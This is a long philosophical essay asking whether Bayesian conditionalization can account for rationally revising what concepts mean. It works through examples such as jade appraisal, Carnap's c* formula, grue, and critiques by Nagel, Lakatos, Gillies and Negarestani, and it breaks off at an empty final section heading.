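# Can Bayesian reasoning capture all of rationality if an agent can revise what its concepts mean?

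## What is Bayesian reasoning, and where does meaning enter it?

Bayesian reasoning is a method for forming and changing beliefs under uncertainty. It treats beliefs as having degrees, which follow the laws of probability and change by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. Statisticians use it to analyse data, programmers use it in software that must act on incomplete information, and philosophers study it, under the name Bayesian epistemology, as an account of how a rational person ought to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms, one for how degrees of belief should fit together at a given time and one for how they should change. They hope to explain a wide range of good intellectual habits with little or nothing more.

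Both norms apply to a set of propositions that they do not themselves supply. Critics point out that a reflective person sometimes changes this set, for example by deciding that an old word lumped two things together or never referred to anything. Their complaint, the fixed-meaning objection, is that Bayesian reasoning presupposes settled meanings and so cannot cover the rational revision of meanings.

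### Credences, propositions and one update

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, and Bayesians model it as the set of possible situations in which the sentence is true.

Suppose an appraiser is holding a polished green stone and considers four possibilities: jadeite, nephrite, dyed quartz and serpentine. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that are both called jade, so the proposition that the stone is jade is the set {jadeite, nephrite}. The propositions form an algebra, a collection that also contains the "not" of any member and the "and" and "or" of any two. Four possibilities yield sixteen propositions, from the empty set, which is true in none of the possibilities, to the whole set, which is true in all of them.

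Her credences count as probabilities if they meet three conditions. No credence is negative, the whole set gets a credence of 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, her credence in "A or B" is the sum of her credences in each. So if she gives 0.2 to jadeite and 0.2 to nephrite, she must give 0.4 to jade. A common defence of these conditions is that people who break them will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. In Lopez's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, a racegoer gives each of four corgis an 80 per cent chance of winning and therefore pays $4 for a set of bets that returns $1.25.

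Now the appraiser draws a steel knife across the stone, and the knife leaves no mark. Assume that serpentine would have scratched and the other three would not. The evidence E is then the set {jadeite, nephrite, quartz}. Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E and nothing more, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E:

Cr_new(H) = Cr_old(H | E) = Cr_old(H and E) / Cr_old(E)

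She sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and multiplies the other probabilities by the same factor, here 2, so that they sum to 1 again.

| Possibility | Before the knife test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Jadeite | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nephrite | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dyed quartz | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Serpentine | 0.5 | 0 |

Her credence in jade rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer by another route:

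Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E) = 1 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Bayes' theorem is useful because people often know how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and want to know how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

The middle column shows her prior, which is her credences before she gets the evidence in question. The two norms restrict this prior very little. With a strange enough prior, someone could see a hundred black ravens, become less confident that the next will be black, and still obey both norms.

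Conditionalization also preserves ratios between probabilities. Jadeite was twice as probable as quartz before the test and remains so afterward, because E fits both equally well. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls the rule rigid for this reason and argues for a looser one when a person learns that E is true and at the same time changes her view of how it is true. On his proposal, two propositions true in exactly the same situations may still justify different updates. So even before anyone's vocabulary changes, it is disputed whether sets of situations carry enough information.

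### The assignment of propositions to words

The arithmetic above assigns probabilities to sets of possibilities, not to the word "jade". Someone had already decided that the word corresponds to the set {jadeite, nephrite}. *Conditioning and Interpretation Shifts* (Romeijn 2012) represents this decision as a separate part of the model, an interpretation function I. For a sentence s and a possibility w, I(w, s) is 1 if s is true in w and 0 otherwise. The proposition that s expresses is the set of all w for which I(w, s) = 1. An agent needs I to conditionalize on what s means, and Bayes' theorem doesn't help the agent choose it.

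The physicist Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, was unusually open about this step. He imagined a robot that reasons by probability, and required every proposition it handles to have "an unambiguous meaning" to the robot and to be definitely true or false. This allowed "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" but excluded the claim that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's, though Jaynes hoped to relax the restriction later. In a footnote, he considered how a machine could be aware of what a proposition means to people. He replied that for his purposes the problem was "almost nonexistent", because the rules of plausible reasoning supply the mathematical equivalent of that awareness. This seems too quick. The rules do determine how one proposition affects the probability of another, and that may be a large part of meaning. But the designer still chooses the propositions,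 and the robot has no evident way to discover that one of them was badly chosen.

Ordinary software involves the same step. A programmer who writes a mail filter declares a variable called "spam" and labels thousands of messages 1 or 0. The program then revises the probability that the variable equals 1, and those labels connect the variable to actual mail. If the office later decides that newsletters count as spam too, the calculation doesn't change, so the program still estimates the probability that a message is spam under the old definition. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) goes further in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. He argues that formal languages, such as code, can express only ideas that people can define precisely, whereas natural languages are full of concepts without fixed boundaries. He concludes that ideal reasoning should not rest on true-or-false propositions.

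A Bayesian might try to avoid the issue by assigning probabilities directly to sentences. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* sets out both this version and the one that assigns them to propositions, and their axioms are nearly the same. The sentence version works better when someone doesn't realise that two descriptions fit the same situation. Lois Lane can give "Superman will save the world today" a higher probability than "Clark Kent will save the world today", even though the two are true in the same circumstances. She has to give them equal probabilities only once she is certain that they are either both true or both false.

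The problem returns when we compare a sentence's probability on Monday with its probability on Tuesday, because the comparison is pointless unless the sentence means the same thing on both days. In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) therefore includes this assumption in the rule of conditionalization. If a fully rational subject acquires total evidence E between two times, and the content of sentence S does not change, then the subject's new credence in S should equal the old credence in S given E. He notes that when the content does change, a person's credences in propositions may obey conditionalization while her credences in sentences do not.

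The green stone example shows how this can happen. Suppose that just before the knife test the appraiser goes to work for a dealer who reserves the word "jade" for jadeite, and she adopts his usage. Before the test, her credence in "This stone is jade" was 0.4 under the old usage. After the test, it is 0.4 under the new usage, because her credence that the stone is jadeite has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. Her credence in every proposition in the algebra is exactly what conditionalization requires, but someone who tracked only the sentence would conclude that the test had taught her nothing.

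A theory of rationality need not accommodate every such change in meaning. It can ignore the change in one of Romeijn's examples, where a man is nearly certain in the afternoon that if he drinks a bottle of whiskey that night, he will be unfit to drive early the next morning. After drinking it, he is more confident that he will be fit. Romeijn suggests that "fit to drive" may now cover situations in which the man puts several lives at risk, including his own. A hiring case that Romeijn takes from the literature on belief revision is harder to dismiss, because the change looks like a sensible response to evidence. A department sees surprising names on a committee's shortlist, infers that the committee is using different criteria from the ones everyone had assumed, and comes to understand "most suitable candidate" differently.

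Romeijn's main result is that a Bayesian can handle some interpretation shifts by conditionalizing. His test case comes from the logician Johan van Benthem, and a version with two lamps, at least one of which is on, is easiest to follow. Alice can see only the left lamp and Bob only the right. There are three possibilities (left only, both, right only), each with credence 1/3. Someone truthfully announces that Alice does not know that the right lamp is on. This eliminates "right only", because there Alice would have seen a dark lamp and inferred that the other was lit. Before the announcement, the sentence "Bob does not know that the left lamp is on" was true in "both" and in "right only", so conditionalizing gives it a credence of 1/2. But the correct credence is 0, because Bob heard the announcement too and now knows in either remaining possibility that the left lamp is on.

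Romeijn repairs the model by having each possibility also record which situation Alice has in mind and which Bob has. This turns three possibilities into eight. The announcement eliminates every one that involves "right only" in any way, and the probability of the sentence about Bob drops to 0, as it should. But the modeller must foresee each way in which the sentence might shift and include it from the start. The shift is also mild, since "know" arguably means what it always meant and only the time of speaking has changed. Chalmers likewise separates sentences whose content varies with words like "now" from sentences whose concepts have changed, and the critics are worried about changes in concepts.

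### Four kinds of meaning revision

From here on, "meaning revision" means that a sentence or an agent's internal symbol comes to express a different proposition. It takes four forms.

An agent can add a term. This often poses no problem, because the term only labels a set already in her algebra, as when the appraiser coins "hardstone" for {jadeite, nephrite, quartz}. A problem arises when the new term stands for something she had never considered, such as a convincing new synthetic (philosophers call this awareness growth). None of her sixteen propositions singles it out, so she had no credence in it, not even a credence of 0, and conditionalization can only rescale credences she already has.

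When an old term is split in two, its probability has to be divided as well. For example, a colleague who never learned to distinguish jadeite from nephrite might give a probability of 0.4 to a single possibility, jade. When he finds out that the word covers two minerals, he has to divide the 0.4 between them, but setting ruled-out possibilities to zero and rescaling the rest doesn't determine the proportion.

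Dropping a term is different from disbelieving in the thing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. A chemist with credence 0 in "this metal contains phlogiston" still has the sentence in her language and gives its negation credence 1, whereas a chemist who has dropped the term no longer asks whether the metal contains phlogiston. Conditionalization can lower a credence to 0, but it doesn't change the size of the algebra.

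Finally, a word can stay while its meaning changes. The standard example is "mass". In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and this can seem to be part of the word's meaning. In Einstein's physics, the sum generally fails because the parts' kinetic energy and binding energy also contribute. Whether Einstein gave the word a new meaning or corrected a belief about the old quantity is disputed. Real cases tend to combine the four forms. In 2006, for example, astronomers redefined "planet" and introduced "dwarf planet" in the same resolution.

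### Three strengths of the objection

The fixed-meaning objection is really three claims, and it is easy to argue for one of them and announce another.

1. Conditionalization alone does not cover meaning revision.
2. No added probabilistic rule covers it either.
3. No formal rule of any kind covers it.

Each claim entails the ones above it, and each threatens a different Bayesian position.

The standard Bayesian rule requires credences to change by conditionalization and only by conditionalization. If conditionalization alone falls short, the rule must drop the "only". Most Bayesians could accept that, since they already face counterexamples that have nothing to do with meaning. For example, a man who was certain last March that he was having spaghetti for dinner has since forgotten and is no longer certain, but conditionalization never lowers a certainty. Some Bayesians have retreated to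 a weaker principle, on which anyone who has a plan for responding to evidence E should plan to conditionalize on it. A person whose concepts change when she learns E probably had no such plan, so she doesn't violate the principle, but it gives her no guidance either.

The claim that no added probabilistic rule will do is aimed at Bayesianism as a full theory of rational belief. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler make a related complaint in *Rationality of Belief*. They argue that the Bayesian approach begins with a prior and models only one very limited form of learning, so it cannot describe how anyone arrives at a prior. Their concern is where the probabilities come from, but the point also applies to meanings, because a prior is defined over an algebra of propositions, and anyone who specifies a prior has already settled which propositions there are. The claim is hard to establish in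 full, however, because a single adequate rule would refute it. One of the candidates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through several authors, keeps the ratio of credence between two old theories constant when a third is added, but leaves open how much credence the new theory gets.

The claim that no formal rule can handle meaning revision threatens Bayesianism as a full theory of rationality. Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* uses "strong bayesianism" for the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality which should inform how we think about less capable agents. That view is already in difficulty if probabilistic rules cannot handle meaning revision, since believing rationally is part of being rational. But its defender could concede that probability theory does not choose concepts and add another procedure that does, perhaps a program that proposes vocabularies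 and discards those that work badly. The result would still be a formal theory with Bayesian reasoning at its centre. If no formal rule can handle meaning revision, this combined theory fails too, and so does every non-Bayesian rival that consists of formal rules. To establish that, a critic would need an argument about rules in general or about what it takes to have a concept, because premises about probability are not enough.

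## Why do critics say a Bayesian reasoner needs its meanings fixed in advance?

Critics first raised this objection against the inductive logic that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on from 1942 until his death in 1970. Inductive logic is a system of rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The calculation starts from a language whose basic predicates (words for properties, such as "green" or "heavy") already have their meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, any sentence that is true by the rules of the chosen language gets the maximum value of 1 whatever the evidence, so evidence can count against claims made in the language but not against the language itself.

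Carnap sometimes imagined the reasoner as a robot. In a passage that appears in Groves (2015), *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, he described the robot's first credences as ones "that we initially build in", which it then adjusts as data come in. The picture that later critics attack, of a machine whose builders decide what it can think about, therefore came partly from Carnap himself.

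"Fixed in advance" could mean that a reasoner must keep its meanings constant during one calculation, or for as long as it exists. The first requirement is mild, and anyone who does a sum on paper accepts something like it, but the second would be a serious defect in a theory of rationality.

### Nagel: a language for all future science

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, shared many of Carnap's sympathies but rejected his inductive logic in an essay of 1963. His complaint about language comes to this:

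1. Carnap's formulas can give the same hypothesis different degrees of support from the same evidence, depending on which basic predicates the language contains.
2. Science keeps adding predicates, and nobody can foresee which ones.
3. So a degree of support calculated today is correct only if today's language already contains every basic predicate that science will ever need.
4. Nobody has such a language, and nobody who had one could know it.

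The first premise is true of Carnap's early formulas. Wesley Salmon proved it for a class of them, and *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* accepts his result but denies that it is a good reason to abandon the formulas.

Nagel also disliked the way Carnap's rules treat all individuals alike, and all basic predicates alike. *Ernest Nagel* (2006), an entry in The Philosophy of Science: Encyclopedia, describes the exchange that followed. Nagel used the example of water samples from a single reservoir. Carnap answered that the rule doesn't apply to a scientist who knows whether the water in the reservoir is uniform, because she knows more than the rule assumes. The entry points out that he didn't explain what she should do instead. Predicates raise the same problem. To treat a set of predicates alike, she needs some reason to think that they are the right set, and the calculation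 can't provide one.

The third step is the weak one, because it follows only if the aim is a single number that stays correct for all time. In 1950 Carnap called certain strict requirements on his languages "essential for inductive logic". But Groves shows that he later loosened those requirements and came to think that a language should suit a particular investigation. A statistician may record people's ages in whole years because she doesn't need the months. She may ignore the order of a die's results, but she shouldn't ignore the order of daily weather reports, because rain tends to follow rain. On this later view, nobody needs a language complete for all of science. The statistician has to keep her vocabulary fixed while she calculates, but she can choose another for the next study.

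### Lakatos: reprogramming the machine

In July 1965 Carnap attended a conference session on inductive logic in London. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and one of the organisers, published a long critical essay in the proceedings in 1968, although Carnap had seen an early draft and asked him not to print it there. The essay was reprinted as *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978).

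Lakatos argued from history that major theoretical advances have changed the language of science, and with it scientists' view of which observations support which hypotheses, and that more such changes are likely. A machine that calculates in the old language can learn a great deal, but only what that language can express, and it cannot reach the new one by calculation. So after each advance, he wrote, "the inductive machine may have to be reprogrammed", and the machine will have done none of the reasoning that led to the new program.

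The example of mass from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose that builders brought up on Newton make it a rule of the machine's language that the mass of a whole equals the sum of the masses of its parts. Call this rule A. The machine's credence in A is 1, and for any evidence E to which it gives a credence above 0,

Cr(A | E) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E) = Cr(E) / Cr(E) = 1

Now the machine receives a measurement showing that a helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two protons and two neutrons have separately. It has to conclude that the instrument was faulty or that something escaped, even after a thousand better measurements.

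A Bayesian will answer that the builders should have given A a credence of 0.99 and let the measurements lower it. That works when the builders suspect that a principle might fail and can describe the failure in the machine's language. But Lakatos was thinking of advances that nobody had foreseen in this way. His remark is an early form of the claim that programmers set a machine's meanings, although his "machine" was a metaphor for a theory of confirmation, not an actual computer.

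Lakatos thought Carnap had set out to find true axioms and one perfect language of science, then quietly settled for a way of keeping beliefs consistent with one another. Groves thinks this is a misreading and that Carnap never sought such axioms or such a language. As early as 1937, Carnap had written that "everyone is at liberty to build his own logic", and he regarded the choice between systems as practical.

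This defence shows that Carnap did not fail at his own project, but it leaves much of Lakatos's criticism standing. If people choose a language because it is useful, the choice is not a step in the calculation of credences. But Lakatos did not show that the machine must keep its first language forever, and his own wording allows its users to reprogram it as often as science requires.

### Howson: a prior as a plan for every future

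Colin Howson, a student of Lakatos, made the related point in 1976 that anyone who adopts a prior has already fixed how she will respond to all future experience.

A small case makes this vivid. Someone is about to draw four balls from a bag, and she assumes that each will be black or white. There are sixteen possible sequences, and her prior gives a number to each. Say she thinks every total of black balls, from none to four, equally likely, and every order equally likely for a given total. Then four blacks in a row gets 1/5, and each of the four sequences with exactly three blacks gets 1/20. If the first three balls are black, her credence that the fourth will be black is

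(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5

If the draws go black, black, white, the same method gives 3/5. She could have written down both answers, and the answers for the other six possible openings, before drawing any balls. But if the third ball is striped, she has no answer, because none of her sixteen sequences contains a striped ball.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent may change her credences only by conditionalizing, as the standard Bayesian rule says. If so, each set of credences comes from the one before it, over the same algebra, and the original stock of propositions lasts for ever. If she merely has to conditionalize while her vocabulary stays the same, she can draw up a new list that includes striped balls, but she has no guidance about what credences to assign to the propositions on it.

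Howson nevertheless went on to become one of the leading philosophical defenders of Bayesian reasoning, as Hartmann (2024) notes in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*.

### Gillies: a condition of use

In *Bayesianism and the Fixity of the Theoretical Framework* (2001), the philosopher Donald Gillies argued that Bayesian methods are appropriate only when investigators have a fixed and known theoretical framework and can reasonably suppose that it will not change during the investigation.

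One of his examples is a game of red or blue that Karl Popper devised. A player starts with a score of 0 and tosses a fair coin on each go, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The player then announces "blue" if the score is zero or more and "red" if it is below zero. A statistician hears only the colours. She assumes that their order carries no information, and she begins with the same kind of even-handed prior as the person with the bag. After b blues in n goes, her credence in blue on the next go is therefore (b + 1)/(n + 2).

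Suppose she hears 98 blues and then two reds. Her credence that the next result will be blue is 99/102, or about 0.97. In fact, the next result cannot be blue. The score must have dropped from 0 to −1 when the results changed from blue to red, and the second red took it to −2. One more toss makes it −1 or −3, and the player announces "red" either way.

If her prior treats order as irrelevant, her credences about the remaining goes will still treat it as irrelevant, no matter what further data she gets. A classical statistician, who tests her assumptions separately, would notice the long runs of one colour and reject the assumption that the goes are independent.

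Bayesians reply that she should have included hypotheses on which order matters. That would have worked here, but only if someone had thought of them. The words "red" and "blue" keep the same clear meanings throughout; the problem is in her hypotheses. Gillies's "framework" covers more than meanings, so his examples can support a general worry about unforeseen possibilities without showing anything special about concepts.

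Gillies also gives an example from medicine, where experts use their knowledge of causes to draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others. The diagram implies that certain symptoms are independent once other facts are known. When hospital data contradict this, someone has to redraw the diagram, and Gillies recommends Popper's method of making a conjecture, testing it, and replacing it if it fails.

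In reply, Hartmann (2004) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications* that Bayesians can test networks too. If the data are impossible given the network, Bayes' theorem reduces the network's probability to zero. Real data will usually be very improbable rather than impossible, but the effect is similar. Alternatively, researchers can begin with several candidate networks and eliminate them as data arrive. He admitted that a failed test doesn't identify the faulty assumption, and that eliminating candidates one by one may take more computing power than anyone has.

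As Hartmann describes them, these methods compare ways of connecting variables that someone has already named. For example, doctors who have never distinguished the two main types of diabetes might draw up a network with a single variable for the disease. The methods may show that the network fits badly, but not that the variable should be split or where to split it.

Gillies requires only that a framework hold through one investigation. But investigators often can't tell beforehand whether it will. Physicists in the 1890s, for example, could reasonably have supposed that Newton's mechanics would survive their work on light and motion. To apply his condition, investigators must also judge how stable their framework is, and they can't do that by conditionalizing inside it.

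### Negarestani: the mind that only predicts

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani extends the objection from theories of science to theories of mind. His essay *Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind*, published by Glass Bead, attacks the idea that intelligence consists of induction, the projection of past patterns onto new cases. He names four versions: Carnap's learning machine; Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which favours patterns that short programs can generate; Marcus Hutter's view that intelligence is data compression; and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Bayesian programme for artificial general intelligence.

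The first of the three problems concerns memory. A reasoner who learns from past observations has to trust her records of them, but she has only her present brain state to go on. Someone holding a half-deflated ball remembers that it was once fully inflated, but the same brain state could have arisen in a world where it never was. The second problem, about prediction, is David Hume's. Logic alone does not let us infer what we haven't observed from what we have, and defending such inferences by their past success assumes what we are trying to prove.

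The problems of justifying our trust in memory and in induction are old and serious, but neither has much to do with fixed meanings, because someone who revises her concepts every week also relies on memory and expects bread to nourish her tomorrow.

The third problem is closer to the subject. Can a purely inductive mind give an account of itself, of the very model of mind that it uses, without the account's being arbitrary? Negarestani answers no, adapting an argument by Hilary Putnam that draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It has four steps:

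1. The mind is a consistent formal system that includes some arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, there are sentences that the system can neither prove nor disprove.
3. The mind can settle such a sentence only by a finite proof inside the system.
4. So it cannot know whether the model it inhabits is a standard one, in which the sentence is true, or a non-standard one, in which it is false.

Negarestani concludes that the mind's description of itself is indeterminate, and therefore arbitrary. He allows that the mind might switch to a new system, but says the same question would then arise about that system. He also restricts the argument to minds that only perform induction, because critics had objected to Putnam's broader version.

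The argument fails as it stands because it uses "model" in two senses. In logic, a model is a structure in which a set of sentences is true, and Gödel's theorem implies that an incomplete system leaves open which structure its sentences describe. A model of mind is something like a program. An agent can know exactly which program it runs without being able to prove every truth of arithmetic, and programmers routinely write programs that print their own code.

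The third step is also doubtful for a Bayesian mind, which can assign a credence of, say, 0.7 to a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove and continue reasoning. Negarestani recommends combining induction with other methods, but if a computer could carry out that combination, and it was consistent and included arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem it would have unprovable sentences too.

Negarestani has a better argument about simplicity. People who model the mind as a predictor often use one general measure of simplicity to choose between theories. He objects that judgements of simplicity depend on context and on what the theories mean. A false theory can be simpler than a true one in some contexts, and a question that makes sense in one theory may be badly posed in its rival. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could sensibly ask how much of it a metal had lost, but more accurate answers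 would not have produced modern chemistry, which required them to drop the question. A machine that ranks theories only by how briefly they encode the data has no obvious way to judge that a question was a bad one, although a defender might hope that the judgement would show up indirectly in better compression.

Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) draws on the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom for a positive account of concepts. On this view, to have a concept is to take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, where participants can criticize the concept itself. This account of what concepts are challenges more than Bayesian theories, because it implies that prediction alone could never amount to conceptual thought.

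Even so, the essay ends by contrasting over-confident Bayesian methods with modest ones. Negarestani objects to the claim that one method can replace all the others, and he allows for a Bayesian who doesn't make that claim.

### The modest reply: local inquiries

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony had already described such a Bayesian. In *Scientific Inference* (1970) he proposed that people assign probabilities within a particular inquiry rather than once and for all. An inquiry has a problem, a few hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and a catch-all, the proposition that none of those hypotheses is true. Investigators should give each seriously proposed hypothesis enough credence that evidence could favour it. If somebody suggests a new hypothesis, investigators can begin a new inquiry with new priors.

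This reply answers much of the criticism. People conducting an inquiry need words only for the matter at hand, so they don't need Nagel's complete language. They can reprogram Lakatos's machine between inquiries, and Gillies's condition holds within a well-chosen inquiry. But anyone who accepts the reply must give up the hope that conditionalization alone could take a reasoner from her first credences to her last.

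The drawback of the local view becomes clear when one inquiry replaces another. After the knife test, the appraiser with the green stone gave jadeite 0.4, nephrite 0.4 and dyed quartz 0.2. Then a colleague tells her about a new synthetic that looks just like jade. The local view permits her to start again with fresh priors over the four possibilities, but she shouldn't throw away what she learned from the test. If she takes the test into account when she sets the new priors, she mustn't conditionalize on it again. If she leaves it out, she has to work out how probable she would have found the synthetic before a test whose result she already knows. She also had to decide that the old inquiry was over. Shimony leaves these matters to her judgement, which may be sensible, but it means that some of her most important reasoning isn't part of any Bayesian calculation.

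Writing about Lakatos in 2024, Hartmann is similarly modest about Bayesianism. He treats it like any scientific theory, which is justified by its usefulness and may one day be replaced by a better one. He grants that the fixed algebra is often a strong idealisation. If a friend mentions an ice cream parlour you had never heard of, or an opponent in a debate makes an argument you hadn't anticipated, you have no prior for it.

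Hartmann's hardest case is scientific theory change. Some Bayesians say that the new theory was always part of the old theory's catch-all. Hartmann finds this unsatisfactory because the catch-all may contain many theories, and a credence in the whole of it doesn't provide a prior for the one that eventually turns up. He points to logical theories of belief revision that can in principle handle such cases, and to work by economists and philosophers on growing awareness, which nobody has yet applied to theory change in science. He leaves his own detailed answer for another occasion.

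## Does the choice of language change what the evidence supports?

It can, and eight emeralds are enough to show it. Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, a paper of 1945, set out the formula that Nagel and others later attacked, and called it c*. Suppose someone has examined n things and s of them had property M. Her credence that the next one has M should be

(s + w) / (n + k)

Here k is the number of cells in her language and w is the number of cells that M covers. A cell is a description that specifies, for each of the language's basic predicates, whether it applies to a thing. If "green" is the only basic predicate, there are two cells, green and not green. Adding "heavy" makes four (green and heavy, green and not heavy, and so on), and each further predicate doubles the number.

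Now an appraiser examines eight emeralds and finds that all eight are green. She doesn't weigh them. Her credence that the ninth will be green depends on which predicates she happens to have:

| Basic predicates | Cells (k) | Cells that are green (w) | Credence that the next is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Green, heavy | 4 | 2 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 |
| Green and four irrelevant ones | 32 | 16 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
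| Green and ten irrelevant ones | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,032/2,056 ≈ 0.50 |
| Bluish, yellowish (green is both) | 4 | 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Before she sees any emeralds, the formula gives w/k, which is 1/2 in the first four rows. After that, it works as if she had also seen k imaginary stones, spread evenly over the cells. Eight real stones easily outweigh two imaginary ones but have little effect against 2,048. A richer language leaves less out, but each new word makes her learn more slowly about colour, even if the word has nothing to do with colour.

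Carnap addressed this part of the problem in 1952 with a family of formulas, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a separate number λ sets how fast the reasoner learns. The credence becomes (s + λw/k)/(n + λ), and c* is the special case where λ equals k. If the appraiser fixes λ at 2 whatever her vocabulary, she gets 9/10 in each of the first four rows but 8.5/10 in the last, because green covers a quarter of the cells there instead of half. Fixing λ therefore stops irrelevant words from changing the credence, but the credence still depends on which colour words she uses.

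### Indifference and the list of possibilities

Carnap called w/k a "purely logical" factor. It descends from the principle of indifference, an old rule for giving equal credence to possibilities when people have no reason to favour one over another. The rule is problematic because the credences depend on how people list the possibilities.

A beginner might list three things the polished green stone could be: jade, dyed quartz or serpentine. Indifference gives jade a probability of 1/3. A mineralogist lists jadeite, nephrite, quartz and serpentine, and since the first two are both jade, the same rule gives jade 1/2. If the knife test then rules out serpentine, the beginner's credence in jade rises to 1/2 and the mineralogist's to 2/3. The test doubles the odds on jade for both of them, so they agree about how strongly it counts, but their final credences differ because they started with different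 priors.

Carnap wrote that the principle of indifference leads to contradictions and has to be abandoned, and he gave an example in which two even-handed priors give very different probabilities. There are 101 things, and the first hundred all have property P. Someone who began by treating every possible sequence of results as equally likely must give probability 1/2 to the last thing's having P. She would give 1/2 whatever the first hundred had been like, so she never learns from what she observes. Someone who began by treating every possible total of things with P as equally likely gives it 101/102. This second prior is c* for a language with one predicate. Carnap admitted that he could not defend c* by its even-handedness, and defended it by its consequences instead.

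Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all depends on how the possibilities are divided. He argues that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many contain something, so if we spread our credence roughly evenly over worlds, the probability of there being nothing is zero. Someone who listed just two possibilities, something and nothing, and treated them as equally likely would get 1/2. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton thinks neither number means anything, because a probability needs background facts to justify it and here there are none.

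### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the disagreement much worse. Call a thing grue if someone examines it before midnight tonight and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. The eight emeralds were all green and all examined today, so they were all grue. If the appraiser's only basic predicate is "grue", c* gives a credence of 9/10 that the next emerald is grue. Suppose nobody examines it until tomorrow. Then it is grue only if it is blue, so she is 90 per cent confident that it is blue, although the same eight emeralds made her 90 per cent confident of green when her basic predicate was "green".

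The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that alone doesn't disqualify it, because whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language you start from. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before midnight and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before midnight and bleen otherwise. Carnap's answer was that people should choose a language whose basic predicates describe things without mentioning places or times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw this as one more practical choice between languages. It is a sensible policy for choosing a language, but it doesn't follow from c*.

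Goodman discussed only a few theories of confirmation, but Titelbaum proved a much more general result in *Not Enough There There* (2010). For any evidence and any two logically independent hypotheses, there is a language that can express them all and in which swapping some of the predicates turns each hypothesis into the other while leaving the evidence equivalent to what it was. A rule that depends only on the pattern of symbols must then treat the two hypotheses alike. Yet we think evidence often favours one hypothesis over another without proving it. In Titelbaum's example, our evidence supports the sun coming over the horizon tomorrow more than it supports a giant Cadillac doing so. To get that result, a theory of evidence must give some properties priority over others, or do something equivalent, before any evidence comes in.

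### Does the difference lie in the prior or in the language?

In their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach deny that any prior is free of assumptions, and they attribute language dependence to differences in the prior. The emerald example supports them. With "green" as the only predicate, c* gives a credence of 1/9 to the first eight emeralds' being green and 1/10 to the first nine's being green. Dividing the second by the first gives the prediction of 9/10. With "heavy" added, the credences are 3/55 and 1/22, and the prediction is 10/12. These are two different opinions about emeralds, and two people with the same vocabulary could hold them. The appraiser can add the word "heavy" and keep her old opinions about colour. Her opinions change only if she uses a formula like c* to derive her prior from her vocabulary.

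I think this is right as far as it goes, but it assumes that both languages can express the propositions in dispute.

 

A beginner who treats jade as a single possibility has no credence, not even zero, that the stone is jadeite, so her disagreement with the mineralogist isn't a difference between two priors over the same propositions. The reply therefore covers only changes of vocabulary that leave the algebra of propositions unchanged.

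Jon Williamson, another Bayesian, gives language a larger role. In his view, people's vocabulary reflects factual knowledge about natural kinds, the groups into which things really fall. Someone who has a word for green and none for grue has inherited knowledge of which similarities are worth tracking. So when her language changes, she may gain knowledge, and her credences should change to match. His method for changing them competes with other rules for carrying credences over to a new vocabulary. The idea fits the beginner, who learns something about stones when she hears that mineralogists have two words where she had one. It doesn't fit the appraiser, who learns nothing about the colour of emeralds by starting to record their weight.

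Titelbaum's argument is also a problem for Williamson. Suppose some properties are natural and green is one of them. No observation entails that green is natural, so an agent who wants to find this out needs evidence that favours "green is natural" over "grue is natural". But evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only if some properties already have a special status, and she is still trying to find out which ones do. Titelbaum considers the possibilities that people know the special properties without evidence, or that evidence favours hypotheses in ways nobody can ever detect. He prefers to say that what the evidence favours depends partly on the person who has it.

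Williamson could answer that nobody starts from scratch, since each generation inherits a vocabulary that has worked and corrects some of it. That is a plausible account of what people do in practice, although it doesn't justify the preferences the process began with. It is also compatible with Howson and Urbach's view. They attribute the difference between two reasoners to their priors, and Williamson explains why one of those priors might be better informed. If he is right, a person who improves her vocabulary has learned something about the world that she didn't learn by conditionalizing on a proposition in her old algebra.

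### A language for every computable pattern

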